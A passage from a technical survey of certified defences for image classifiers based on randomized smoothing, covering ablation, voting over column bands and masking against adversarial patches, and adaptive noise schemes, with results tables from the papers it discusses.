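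The argument resembles the one for ablation. Suppose the scheme deletes each element with probability p, and an attacker has replaced m elements. The scheme deletes all m replacements with probability p^m. It deletes the m original elements from the unaltered sequence with the same probability, and the remaining elements then have the same distribution in both cases. The winning answer's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^m. Insertions and deletions reduce its share by no more than replacements do. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, for example, no five edits can change the answer.

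*CERT-ED* (2024) extends the scheme from two classes to several and applies it to text by deleting word pieces from a language model's input. A fixed deletion rate is awkward for inputs of different lengths, since p = 0.9 leaves about 100 elements of a sequence of 1,000 but only one or two words of a short sentence. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the rate depend on the length. An attacker who inserts or deletes elements then also changes the rate, so the simple formula no longer applies. The paper's most general algorithm collects votes only for the original sequence. It then checks each sequence within a given number of edits, using a formula to determine whether the winning class keeps its lead. This avoids collecting new votes for each sequence, but the number of sequences to check grows very quickly with the number of edits.

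Some inputs combine words or categories with continuous values, and an attacker may change both. Certifying each part separately is not enough. If the top class has 90% of the votes and either change alone can lower its share by up to 35 points, it keeps its majority after either change but may lose it after both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* therefore uses a single worst-case calculation for both parts. If the continuous noise is Gaussian, the worst base classifier adds the logarithm of the discrete likelihood ratio to the noisy input's position along the direction of the attacker's continuous change and applies one cutoff to the sum.

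### Noise on randomly chosen parts

Ablation protects against changes of any size to a few pixels, which is more than necessary if the attacker can change each pixel only moderately. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines ablation with additive noise for this case. The scheme selects each pixel with probability p, adds Gaussian noise only to the selected pixels, and marks them in an extra channel for the base classifier.

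Suppose an attacker alters r pixels, and the total ℓ2 size of the change is at most ε. With probability Δ = 1 − p^r, at least one altered pixel receives no noise. The copy then shows its exact value and marks it as free of noise, so it could not have come from the original image, and the proof has to assume the worst about its vote. In all other copies every altered pixel has noise, and the usual Gaussian bound applies. The answer cannot change if

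ε < σ(Φ⁻¹((ρ − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ)))).

When p = 1, Δ is 0 and the formula is the same as that of Cohen and colleagues. If the scheme hides the selected pixels instead of adding noise to them, the condition becomes ρ − Δ > ½, the same as for ablation.

At equal ρ, the combination gives a weaker guarantee than either scheme alone. With p = 0.85, r = 3 and ρ = 0.95, it certifies an ε of about 0.50σ. Gaussian noise on every pixel would certify 1.64σ, and hiding the selected pixels would certify changes of any size to three pixels. The formula gives a positive ε only if ρ − Δ is above ½, and under that same condition ablation certifies changes of any size. The combination can therefore do better only by achieving a higher ρ. This is plausible because the network sees 15% of the pixels clean and the rest through noise, which is more than it would see with either of the other schemes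 at the same settings.

Scholten and colleagues compared the three schemes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They let an attacker alter up to three pixels with an ε of 0.35, enough to shift all nine of the pixels' colour values by about 30 steps out of 255. Gaussian noise gave higher accuracy on unaltered images but lower certified accuracy, and ablation gave the reverse. The combined scheme offered better trade-offs than both, though they plot the results without giving the numbers. The result was similar on Cora-ML, where an attacker could delete up to 40 words from one paper and the sparse flipping noise of Bojchevski and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise.

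The comparison somewhat favours the combined scheme, because that scheme has two settings to tune, p and σ. The comparison also counts only protection against this particular attacker. It leaves out that a Gaussian radius of 0.35 would also cover changes spread over the whole image, and that an ablation certificate for three pixels would cover turning them from black to white.

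## How does classifying small visible regions certify against patches?

A patch attacker can change one contiguous region of an image in any way, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. If the base classifier sees only a narrow band of the image at a time, most bands miss the patch, so it can't change the votes on them. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* to certify 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against patches of 5 × 5 pixels. Methods that hide the patch and show the rest of the image have since certified more images.

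### Why scattered pixels are a poor choice

The usual threat model lets the attacker choose the position and contents of one m × m pixel square in the image. The attacker may also know everything about the defence. Levine and Feizi cite an attack that reduced a network's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a patch covering about 2% of the image.

An m × m patch is a special case of an attack on m² pixels, so ablation with scattered visible pixels already gives a guarantee. But scattered pixels are just as likely to hit a compact patch as the same number of altered pixels spread over the image, so the guarantee is no stronger for patches. On CIFAR-10, a copy that shows 25 scattered pixels hits a 5 × 5 patch with a probability of about 0.46, so the winning class needs more than 96% of the votes. Levine and Feizi certified 13.3% of the images this way, and none when they showed 50 pixels or more.

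Neighbouring pixels tend to fall inside or outside the patch together, so a copy can show many more pixels with the same chance of including part of the patch if they are neighbours than if they are scattered. If that chance can be at most 25%, scattered ablation can show only 11 of the 1,024 pixels, while a band of four columns shows 128.

### Counting the bands

Levine and Feizi call their scheme structured ablation. In its most successful version, each copy of the image keeps a band of s adjacent columns and marks the rest as missing. A band that runs past the right edge continues from the left edge, so an image w pixels wide has w bands, one for each starting column.

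Suppose the patch occupies columns i to i + m − 1. A band that starts at column x touches it if x lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. So m + s − 1 bands touch the patch, wherever it is.

For CIFAR-10 with m = 5 and s = 4, the patch touches 8 of the 32 bands. In the worst case, all eight votes move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore guarantees that the prediction won't change. For example, if the winner has 20 votes and the runner-up has 3, the winner still leads by at least 12 to 11 after any such attack.

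Wider bands make the base classifier more accurate but expose more votes to the attacker. The table gives validation results on CIFAR-10 for a 5 × 5 patch, with accuracies in percent.

| Columns shown (s) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the patch can change | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 72.6 | 84.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Certified accuracy | 50.9 | 58.1 | 52.9 | 45.1 |

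With a width of 12 columns, the patch could change half of the votes and turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. The best width hardly depended on patch size, so one trained network can defend against patches of several sizes.

A copy can also show a square block of s × s pixels. An m × m patch then overlaps (m + s − 1)² of the possible block positions. A 12 × 12 block overlaps a 5 × 5 patch as often as a band of four columns does, and it shows slightly more pixels. Even so, the best certified accuracy with blocks was 56.1% on CIFAR-10, 2 points lower than with columns, and on MNIST it was 9 points lower.

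### The exact count

A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 bands, so a program can classify them all and count the votes exactly, as with splitting noise. This takes about 6 milliseconds per image. An exact count is infeasible for scattered ablation, since there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from an MNIST image.

With the best width for each method, the exact count certified 57.4% of the CIFAR-10 validation images, and an estimate from 10,000 random bands certified 50.4%. This gap must come mainly from the stricter condition in the sampled version, which estimated only the winner's share. With s = 4, the condition requires more than 24 of the 32 votes, so the image with 20 votes in the example above would fail it. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, because the true vote share is a multiple of 1/32 and 10,000 samples are easily enough to distinguish neighbouring multiples.

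The exact count also lets the base classifier abstain. The network votes for every class whose score on a band exceeds a threshold, so a band can produce several votes or none. This raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, where many bands are completely black, but raised it by less than 1 point on CIFAR-10.

### Comparison with earlier certificates

The first certified defence against patches, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), used interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit of the network could take under any allowed attack. The table gives Levine and Feizi's comparison for 5 × 5 patches, in percent, with each method at the setting that had the highest certified accuracy.

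| | Interval bounds | Scattered ablation | Structured ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certified | 30.3 | 13.3 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 47.8 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
| MNIST, certified | 60.4 | 7.6 | 52.4 |
| MNIST, unaltered images | 92.0 | 32.4 | 96.5 |

Interval bounds remained better than structured ablation on MNIST, but their inventors doubted the method would scale to ImageNet. Structured ablation did scale, though the results were modest. It certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against 42 × 42 patches and classified 44.6% of unaltered images correctly.

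### Vision transformers

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the voting scheme but replaced Levine and Feizi's convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer and process the hidden area along with the visible band. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Every layer can combine information from all the tokens, however far apart their squares are.

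Because each token includes its position, the program can leave out the tokens of completely hidden squares. With squares 16 pixels wide, for example, a visible band 19 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image touches two or three of the 14 columns of tokens. Salman and colleagues found that dropping the other tokens hardly changed the accuracy.

The table shows their results on ImageNet for a 32 × 32 patch, about 2% of the image. Such a patch touches 50 of the 224 bands, so a guarantee requires a lead of more than 100 votes. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and ViT-B is a larger one.

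| Base classifier | Unaltered images, % | Certified, % | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original version | 44.4 | 14.0 | 149.5 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76.1 | – | 0.7 |

The retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S make the fairest comparison because they are similar in size. ViT-S had 13 points higher certified accuracy and was about ten times as fast. The retrained ResNet-50 did better than the original, partly because Salman and colleagues stopped its training before it overfitted to the bands. They also found that widening the bands from 19 to 37 columns at test time raised ViT-B's accuracy on unaltered images to 73.2% with almost no loss of certified accuracy.

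### Hiding the patch

The highest certified accuracies now come from methods that do not vote over small visible regions. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides one region at a time, so the base classifier sees most of the image. It chooses a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever the patch is. The defender does not know which mask that is, and the attacker may control the predictions under all the others, so PatchCleanser uses two rounds of masks.

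1. Classify the image under each mask. If all predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the resulting predictions agree with the first, return that class.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority class.

The answer is safe if the base classifier returns the correct class for the original image under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that covers it restores the correct class, and no second mask changes this. Any mask that leads to a wrong class fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct class. If the majority class is wrong, the covering mask gives a different class and passes the second round, so the method returns the correct class. If the majority class is correct, every mask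 that gives a different class fails, and the third step returns the majority class.

PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still calls it the best certified defence for single-label classification.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) made masking faster by running the first part of the network only once, on small regions, and applying the masks to its output. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a recent version of voting, using the same kind of transformer for both. Against 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet, PatchCURE certified 53.4% of the images and voting certified 41.2%. On unaltered images, PatchCURE's accuracy was 81.4% and voting's was 71.4%.

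Masking works only if the base classifier still classifies masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of traffic sign images with an ordinary ResNet-50. Training the network on masked images raised this to 60.0% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.4 points. The experiment used 2,000 test images, with one training run per setting.

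*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims a much higher figure, 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, with only one round of masks. The masks cover every possible patch position k times, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the predictions disagree, the classifier returns a class predicted exactly k times, or the majority class if there is none.

This rule does not seem to give a guarantee. The k masks that cover the patch may all yield the correct class, but the attacker may control the other predictions. If one of those also yields the correct class, that class appears k + 1 times, and a wrong majority wins. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover the patch and do not resolve this case. Until someone does, the 75.5% should not count as certified accuracy.

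### Images that may already contain a patch

Voting retains an advantage when the image that reaches the classifier may already contain a patch. If that image is certified, no single patch can change the answer. The original differs from it only within one patch, so the original must get the same answer. Voting can still certify a patched image if the original had a large enough lead. The attack reduces the lead by at most 2(m + s − 1) votes, so an original lead of more than 4(m + s − 1) is enough. In the CIFAR-10 example, that would be more than 32 votes, which is impossible, but narrower bands or smaller patches can lower the required lead enough to make certification possible.

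PatchCleanser and PatchCURE cannot certify an image whose patch has changed the base classifier's prediction. The mask that covers the patch restores the original class, so the predictions no longer all agree. MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once. In Zhou and colleagues' tests against 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet, MRCert guaranteed certificates for both the original and every patched version of 15.6% of the images, compared with 12.1% for voting. In exchange, its ordinary certified accuracy was 39.5%, lower than PatchCURE's and slightly lower than voting's.

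All these certificates assume a limit on the patch's size and usually allow only one patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that artefacts in medical images may be irregular, overlap or occur in several places.

### Gaussian smoothing against patches

None of the comparisons above includes Gaussian smoothing, which would do very badly against patches, as it does against a few scattered pixels. An attacker can change any pixel value by at least half its range, so a change to all 75 values in a 5 × 5 colour patch can always reach an ℓ2 size of 4.3. With σ = 1, the highest noise level that Cohen and colleagues used, 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 3.8, so their classifiers could not certify any CIFAR-10 image against this attacker. Certifying an ImageNet image against a 32 × 32 patch would require σ to be more than seven times the range of a pixel value.

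Structured ablation gives no guarantee against small changes spread over the whole image, as Gaussian smoothing does, because changing one pixel in every column by a single grey level alters every band. When Levine and Feizi attacked their classifier with small changes to every pixel, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

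## Can the noise be adapted to each pixel or input without losing the guarantee?

Gaussian smoothing adds noise of the same strength to every pixel of every image, although some pixels matter less than others and some images tolerate more noise. The standard proof still holds if the strength varies between pixels, as long as those strengths are the same for every image. It fails if they depend on the image. The proof can be repaired in several ways, but none of the resulting methods has clearly outperformed a well-chosen fixed σ.

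### Noise of unequal strength

Suppose that pixel value i gets independent Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation σᵢ. Dividing every pixel value by its σᵢ gives all of them noise of strength 1, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies in the rescaled space. In the original space, the answer then cannot change as long as

‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖₂ < Φ⁻¹(ρ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, with σᵢ² on its diagonal. The left side is the ℓ2 norm of the attacker's change δ after each entry is divided by its σᵢ. The certified region is therefore an ellipsoid with half-axes of length σᵢΦ⁻¹(ρ).

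*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derived this certificate, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) reached the same result with a different derivation. Noise of unequal strength is called anisotropic. The formula also holds if the noise in different pixels is correlated, which tilts the ellipsoid. ANCER keeps the ellipsoid's axes aligned with the pixels to save computation, and a later extension, RANCER, removes this restriction. For uniform noise on [−λᵢ, λᵢ] and ℓ1 changes, the certified region is a stretched diamond in which the sum of |δᵢ|/λᵢ is below 2ρ − 1.

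### Volume or radius

Whether unequal noise certifies more than equal noise depends on how one measures the certified region. The table compares two schemes for a two-pixel image with ρ = 0.9.

| σ₁ and σ₂ | Half-axes | Area | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.64 and 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 and 1.0 | 0.32 and 1.28 | 1.29 | 0.32 |

The areas are equal, but the guaranteed radius is only half as large with unequal noise, because an attacker can concentrate on the first pixel. If σ₂ rose to 2.0 and ρ stayed the same, the area would double and the radius would still be 0.32.

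The guaranteed ℓ2 radius of a certified ellipsoid depends on the smallest σᵢ, while its volume depends on the product of all the σᵢ. Eiras and colleagues report the volume as a "proxy radius", the radius of a ball with the same volume, which equals Φ⁻¹(ρ) times the geometric mean of the σᵢ. A geometric mean is never below the minimum, so the proxy radius is at least as large as the guaranteed radius.

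Volume is also hard to interpret in high dimensions. Suppose half the values of a CIFAR-10 image get σ = 0.25 and the other half get σ = 1.0. At ρ = 0.9 the proxy radius is again 0.64, the same as for equal noise with σ = 0.5. Yet in nearly every direction the ellipsoid extends only about 0.44 from the image. It has the same volume as the equal-noise ball because it extends up to 1.28 in a few directions, which account for almost all the volume in 3,072 dimensions.

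Eiras and colleagues also propose a stricter criterion, under which one certificate is superior to another only if its region contains the other's entire region. ANCER tries to meet this criterion. For each image, it first finds the single σ that gives the largest ball, then adjusts the individual σᵢ to maximize the volume of an ellipsoid that still contains this ball.

On ImageNet with uniform noise, the size of ANCER's improvement depends heavily on the measure. Choosing one noise level per image gave an average certified ℓ1 radius of 0.729. ANCER barely raised this, to 0.730, but doubled the average proxy radius to 1.513. The additional volume is useful only if attackers might change the high-noise pixels more than the others. That could be known in advance for data whose features have different units, but it is less plausible for the pixels of a photograph.

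Unequal Gaussian noise with strengths σᵢ is the sum of equal noise at the smallest σᵢ and extra noise in the other pixels. One can treat the extra noise as part of the base classifier, since the theorem of Cohen and colleagues also covers randomized base classifiers. The scheme is then ordinary Gaussian smoothing at the smallest σᵢ. It gives a larger ℓ2 radius than equal noise at that level only if the extra noise raises ρ, for example because the network was trained on stronger noise or because the extra noise hides misleading pixels.

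### Why a separate σ for each image breaks the proof

The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies between images. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) explains that an image near a decision boundary needs weak noise to preserve the boundary's detail, while an image far from any boundary needs strong noise because sampling limits its certified radius to a multiple of σ. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) leaves the network unchanged and searches for the σ that maximizes each image's radius.

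The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the original and altered images get noise with the same σ. If the altered image gets a different σ, the theorem doesn't guarantee its classification. For example, suppose a one-dimensional base classifier returns class B between −0.1 and 0.1, and class A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, the input 0.3 gets 87% of its votes for A, which gives a certified radius of 0.56. An attacker can move the input to 0, which is within this radius. If σ stayed at 0.5, A would still win with 84% of the votes. But if the search picks σ = 0.05 for the new input, 95% of the votes go to B.

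The same difficulty arises when a network generates the noise. Hong and Hong train a small convolutional network that takes the image and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the noise in each pixel. The means are meant to move the image towards the centre of its class, so that more votes agree. They report that the ℓ2 radius at which certified accuracy is 20% rose from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet.

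Their theorem holds for one fixed set of means and strengths, but the generator may return different ones for an altered image. Changes in the means are especially serious because a generator could recognize the class by itself and add a mean that turns the image into a typical member of that class. Nearly all the votes would then agree, so the formula would certify a large radius for every image, but an attacker could still change the answer by fooling the generator. Hong and Hong limit the range of the means, which makes such an extreme case less likely, but the reported radii are guarantees for the whole system only with a separate proof that the generator's output stays the same around each image.

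### Remembering certified regions

Alfarra and colleagues later added a memory to their scheme, and ANCER uses an adapted version. The program stores the certified region and the answer for each image it has processed. A later image that falls inside a stored region gets the stored answer, whatever noise the search would have chosen for it. If a new region overlaps a stored one with a different answer, the program must shrink the new region or abstain.

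The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, that Eiras and colleagues reported for ImageNet networks trained the way Cohen and colleagues trained theirs. For ANCER, the ℓ2 radius is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 56 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| One σ per image | 59 | 46 | 36 | 24 | 15 |
| ANCER | 70 | 62 | 61 | 42 | 29 |

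These gains are large, but they aren't directly comparable with the figures for fixed σ. With a fixed σ, a certified radius protects an image even if the system only ever receives the altered version, whereas with a memory the protection starts only after the system has processed the original. If the altered image arrives first, no stored region covers it, so the system chooses noise for that image and may return and store a wrong answer. Attackers usually send the altered image without sending the original first.

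Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the images can affect the results. As a precaution, they counted every overlap between two certified regions as an abstention, and they found few overlaps. But this shows only that the test images are far apart, and is little help in predicting what happens when an attacker deliberately sends an image close to another one.

The memory also makes prediction slow. A classifier with fixed σ can predict from a small number of noisy copies without computing a certificate, but a scheme with a memory must certify every image before it can answer. ANCER took 147 seconds per ImageNet image, and comparing a new image with the stored regions takes longer as the memory grows. Eiras and colleagues recommend ANCER for offline use. Súkeník and colleagues consider the results of the early input-dependent schemes, including ANCER, untrustworthy, and say that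 the memory introduces its own problems.

### Limiting how fast σ may vary

Súkeník and colleagues derived the guarantee that still holds when σ varies smoothly from one image to the next. They again look for the worst base classifier, but its boundary is now a sphere instead of a flat plane. The losing region is inside the sphere if the altered image gets weaker noise than the original, and outside it if the noise is stronger.

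In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ can make a guarantee impossible, because the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the shell's radius is 27.7 with σ = 0.5 and 24.9 with σ = 0.45. The shells hardly overlap, so a base classifier could return one class on the outer shell and another on the inner one. The votes at σ = 0.5 then give no information about the answer at σ = 0.45, even if the image is unchanged.

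If the ratio of the altered image's σ to the original's is below the value in the table, no certificate based on ρ can exist, however small the attacker's change.

| ρ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.999, a fixed-noise classifier certifies a radius of 1.55. If σ varies, certifying a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 requires σ to be at least 0.477 for every image within that distance of the input. The full requirement is stricter because the attacker's change also reduces the margin.

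Súkeník and colleagues therefore limit how fast σ may vary. They require that the logarithm of σ changes by at most r times the ℓ2 distance between two images. At a distance R from the original, σ then lies between σe^(−rR) and σe^(rR). They prove that only these two extremes need checking, so a program can increase R until one of them fails. For large d, the resulting radius is roughly

R ≈ Φ⁻¹(ρ)/√(1/σ² + 2dr²).

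With r = 0, this is the formula for fixed σ. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, r = 0.01 reduces the radius by about 7% and r = 0.02 reduces it by about 21%. On ImageNet, r = 0.01 would reduce it by about two thirds. Yet r = 0.01 allows very little adaptation, since σ can differ by only about 10% between two images at a distance of 10.

In the experiments, σ depended on the average distance from the image to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated images tend to lie far from the decision boundary and can take more noise. With r = 0.01 and 0.02, the scheme did better than fixed noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, mainly because some images got a σ large enough to exceed the usual sampling limit. At σ = 0.5 it was generally worse. The approximate formula explains why, since at σ = 0.12 even r = 0.02 reduces the radius by less than 2%.

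Part of the gain at low noise may come from stronger noise, since the average σ was about 5% above the fixed level in some comparisons. Differences in accuracy on unaltered images were not statistically significant. Súkeník and colleagues could not apply the method to ImageNet because of numerical problems, and they conclude that input-dependent noise seems to have limited potential to improve on a fixed σ.

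### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual Randomized Smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, avoids these limits by keeping σ constant around each image. Within a distance R_σ where σ does not change, the classifier gives the same answers as one with fixed σ, so the ordinary guarantee applies. This local constancy seems to be the real reason for the method's greater freedom, since the limits of Súkeník and colleagues apply only when the original and altered images get different noise. Sun and colleagues attribute the freedom instead to a different style of proof.

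To prove that σ is constant, the method treats the choice of σ as a classification task and smooths it as well.

1. A first network receives copies of the image with Gaussian noise of σ = 1.0 and votes for one of the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
2. The standard certificate for this vote gives the radius R_σ within which the chosen level cannot change.
3. A second network classifies copies with the chosen noise level, and the standard certificate gives a radius R_c for the answer.
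4. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Each certificate may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total is the usual 0.001. Splitting the failure probability barely reduces the radius. For example, it falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267 with 100,000 votes, σ = 1 and a measured ρ of 0.8.

Sun and colleagues trained the first network on images labelled with the certified radius that each noise level gives them. This took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards for ImageNet. They then fine-tuned the second network on the chosen noise levels. Both networks receive the images after a diffusion model has removed most of the noise. The table compares the certified accuracy of this method, in percent, with that of fixed noise in the same kind of classifier, using 10,000 votes.

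| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, dual | 71.1 | 46.6 | 25.8 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
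| ImageNet, dual | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The dual scheme is the only classifier in the table that has high accuracy on unaltered images and still certifies some images at radius 2.0. But a fixed σ of 0.5 beats it at every listed radius up to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 on ImageNet. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, a fixed σ of 1.0 beats it by 7 points. The dual scheme leads only on CIFAR-10 at radii of 1.5 and above, where it certifies at most 12% of the images. So anyone who knows roughly which radius matters is better off with a fixed σ.

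The scheme loses accuracy because the first network sometimes picks a poor noise level. Even when it picks the best one, accuracy can suffer because R_σ may be smaller than R_c and limit the final radius. But the scheme needs no memory, and certification takes only 60% longer than with fixed noise (22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1). Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 16 to 20% on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 over Multiscale, the best earlier scheme with input-dependent noise.

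The proof allows a different classifier for each noise level, so the first network can also choose between classifiers trained for different levels. In one test, Sun and colleagues combined a network trained for σ = 0.25 with one trained for σ = 1.0. Stronger individual networks improved the combined classifier, though they plot the results without giving the numbers.

### Discarding noisy copies

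Some systems discard noisy copies that look unreliable, such as those the network is not confident about, and count only the remaining votes. This also changes the noise from one image to the next, because the share of copies that pass the filter depends on the image. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the ordinary formula can then certify a radius within which the answer changes.

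Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and 90% of the survivors vote for class A. Setting ρ to 0.9 in the formula gives a radius of 0.64 for σ = 0.5, but the Gaussian proof does not justify this radius. The proof limits how fast the probability of a fixed region can change, and the region "kept and labelled A" has probability 0.09. The 90% is that probability divided by the probability of being kept, and both change when the attacker moves the image.

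One of their counterexamples has a single feature, with σ = 1. The filter keeps copies below −1, which the network labels 0, and copies above 1, which it labels 1. By symmetry, the predicted label changes at 0. For the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the ordinary formula certifies a radius of 0.19, although the boundary is only 0.1 away. A stricter filter makes the error worse. If it keeps only copies below −3 or above 3, label 0 gets 79% of the surviving votes for the input −0.2, and the formula gives a radius of 0.80, four times the distance to the boundary. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of the surviving votes between ½ and 1, there are filters for which the boundary is arbitrarily close, so the surviving votes alone cannot guarantee a radius.

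The remedy is to keep the discarded copies in the total. Let s_A be the share of all copies that pass the filter and vote for the winner, and s_B the same share for the runner-up. The answer cannot change within

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

This is the general formula of Cohen and colleagues, with "discarded" as an extra outcome that can never win. The classifier stays the same, because dividing all the shares by the number of survivors doesn't affect which class leads. If the remaining 10% of the surviving votes in the first example all go to one rival, s_A is 0.09, s_B is 0.01 and the radius is 0.25 instead of 0.64. In the counterexample with the input −0.1, the formula gives exactly 0.1, the true distance to the boundary. In practice, the program uses a lower confidence bound for s_A and an upper one for s_B, which requires no extra runs of the network.

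The ordinary formula is still valid with shares computed from the surviving copies if the filter keeps a fixed convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 form such a region, so discarding copies outside that range is safe. Clipping or denoising every copy is also safe, because it discards nothing and counts as part of the base classifier. A confidence filter usually fails the convexity condition because it keeps several separate regions, as in the counterexample.

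For some filters that keep a non-convex region, Khilji and colleagues can prove that the surviving noise never spreads more widely than the original Gaussian. This makes a certificate based on the Rényi divergence valid for shares computed from only the surviving copies, and it can be larger than the certificate that counts the discarded copies. They tested the Rényi certificate on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, it certified 381 images, while the certificate that counts discarded copies certified none. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing without a filter certified 529.

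They also examined an image classifier released with AuditVotes, a 2026 method that keeps only noisy copies on which the network's confidence exceeds 0.9. The test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with σ = 0.25, and about half of the noisy copies passed the filter. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.1% by the ordinary formula, 32.0% when the total included the discarded copies, and 39.2% without any filter. The filter therefore lowered certified accuracy by 7 points, although the ordinary formula showed a gain of 21.

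Khilji and colleagues then searched for actual failures among 128 images selected without looking at the network's output. For 12 of them, they found and confirmed an altered image inside the supposed radius that got a different answer. They did not draw the 128 images at random, so we can't infer from this how common such failures are. Finally, they used the sound certificate to compare nine settings of the confidence threshold, and the best one discarded nothing.

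## What changes when the noise is applied to a rotation angle or blur strength?

Randomizing the strength of a blur or a brightness change, instead of adding noise to the pixels, makes it possible to certify changes far too large for Gaussian smoothing. The proof involves only one or two numbers, regardless of how many pixels the image has. Rotation and scaling are harder, because two rotations in a row don't give quite the same pixels as one larger rotation. Methods that handle them still need noise in the pixels or inside a network that imitates the transformation, and they certify fewer images.

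### One parameter, thousands of pixels

Suppose an image 224 pixels wide is black on the left half and white on the right. Rotating it by one degree alters only pixels along the edge between the halves, but the ℓ2 size of this change is about 23. With σ = 1 and 100,000 votes, Gaussian smoothing can certify changes of ℓ2 size 3.8 at most. Brightening an ImageNet picture by adding 0.4 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is an even larger change, with an ℓ2 size of 155, and certifying it would take a σ above 40.

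Image changes such as rotation, blur and brightness shifts can fool ordinary networks. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) attacked an ImageNet network by changing the brightness by up to 0.4, which lowered its accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%. The threat model allows any parameter value in a range, such as any angle between −30° and 30°. That range contains infinitely many angles, so a program can't test them one by one.

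### Voting over blur strengths

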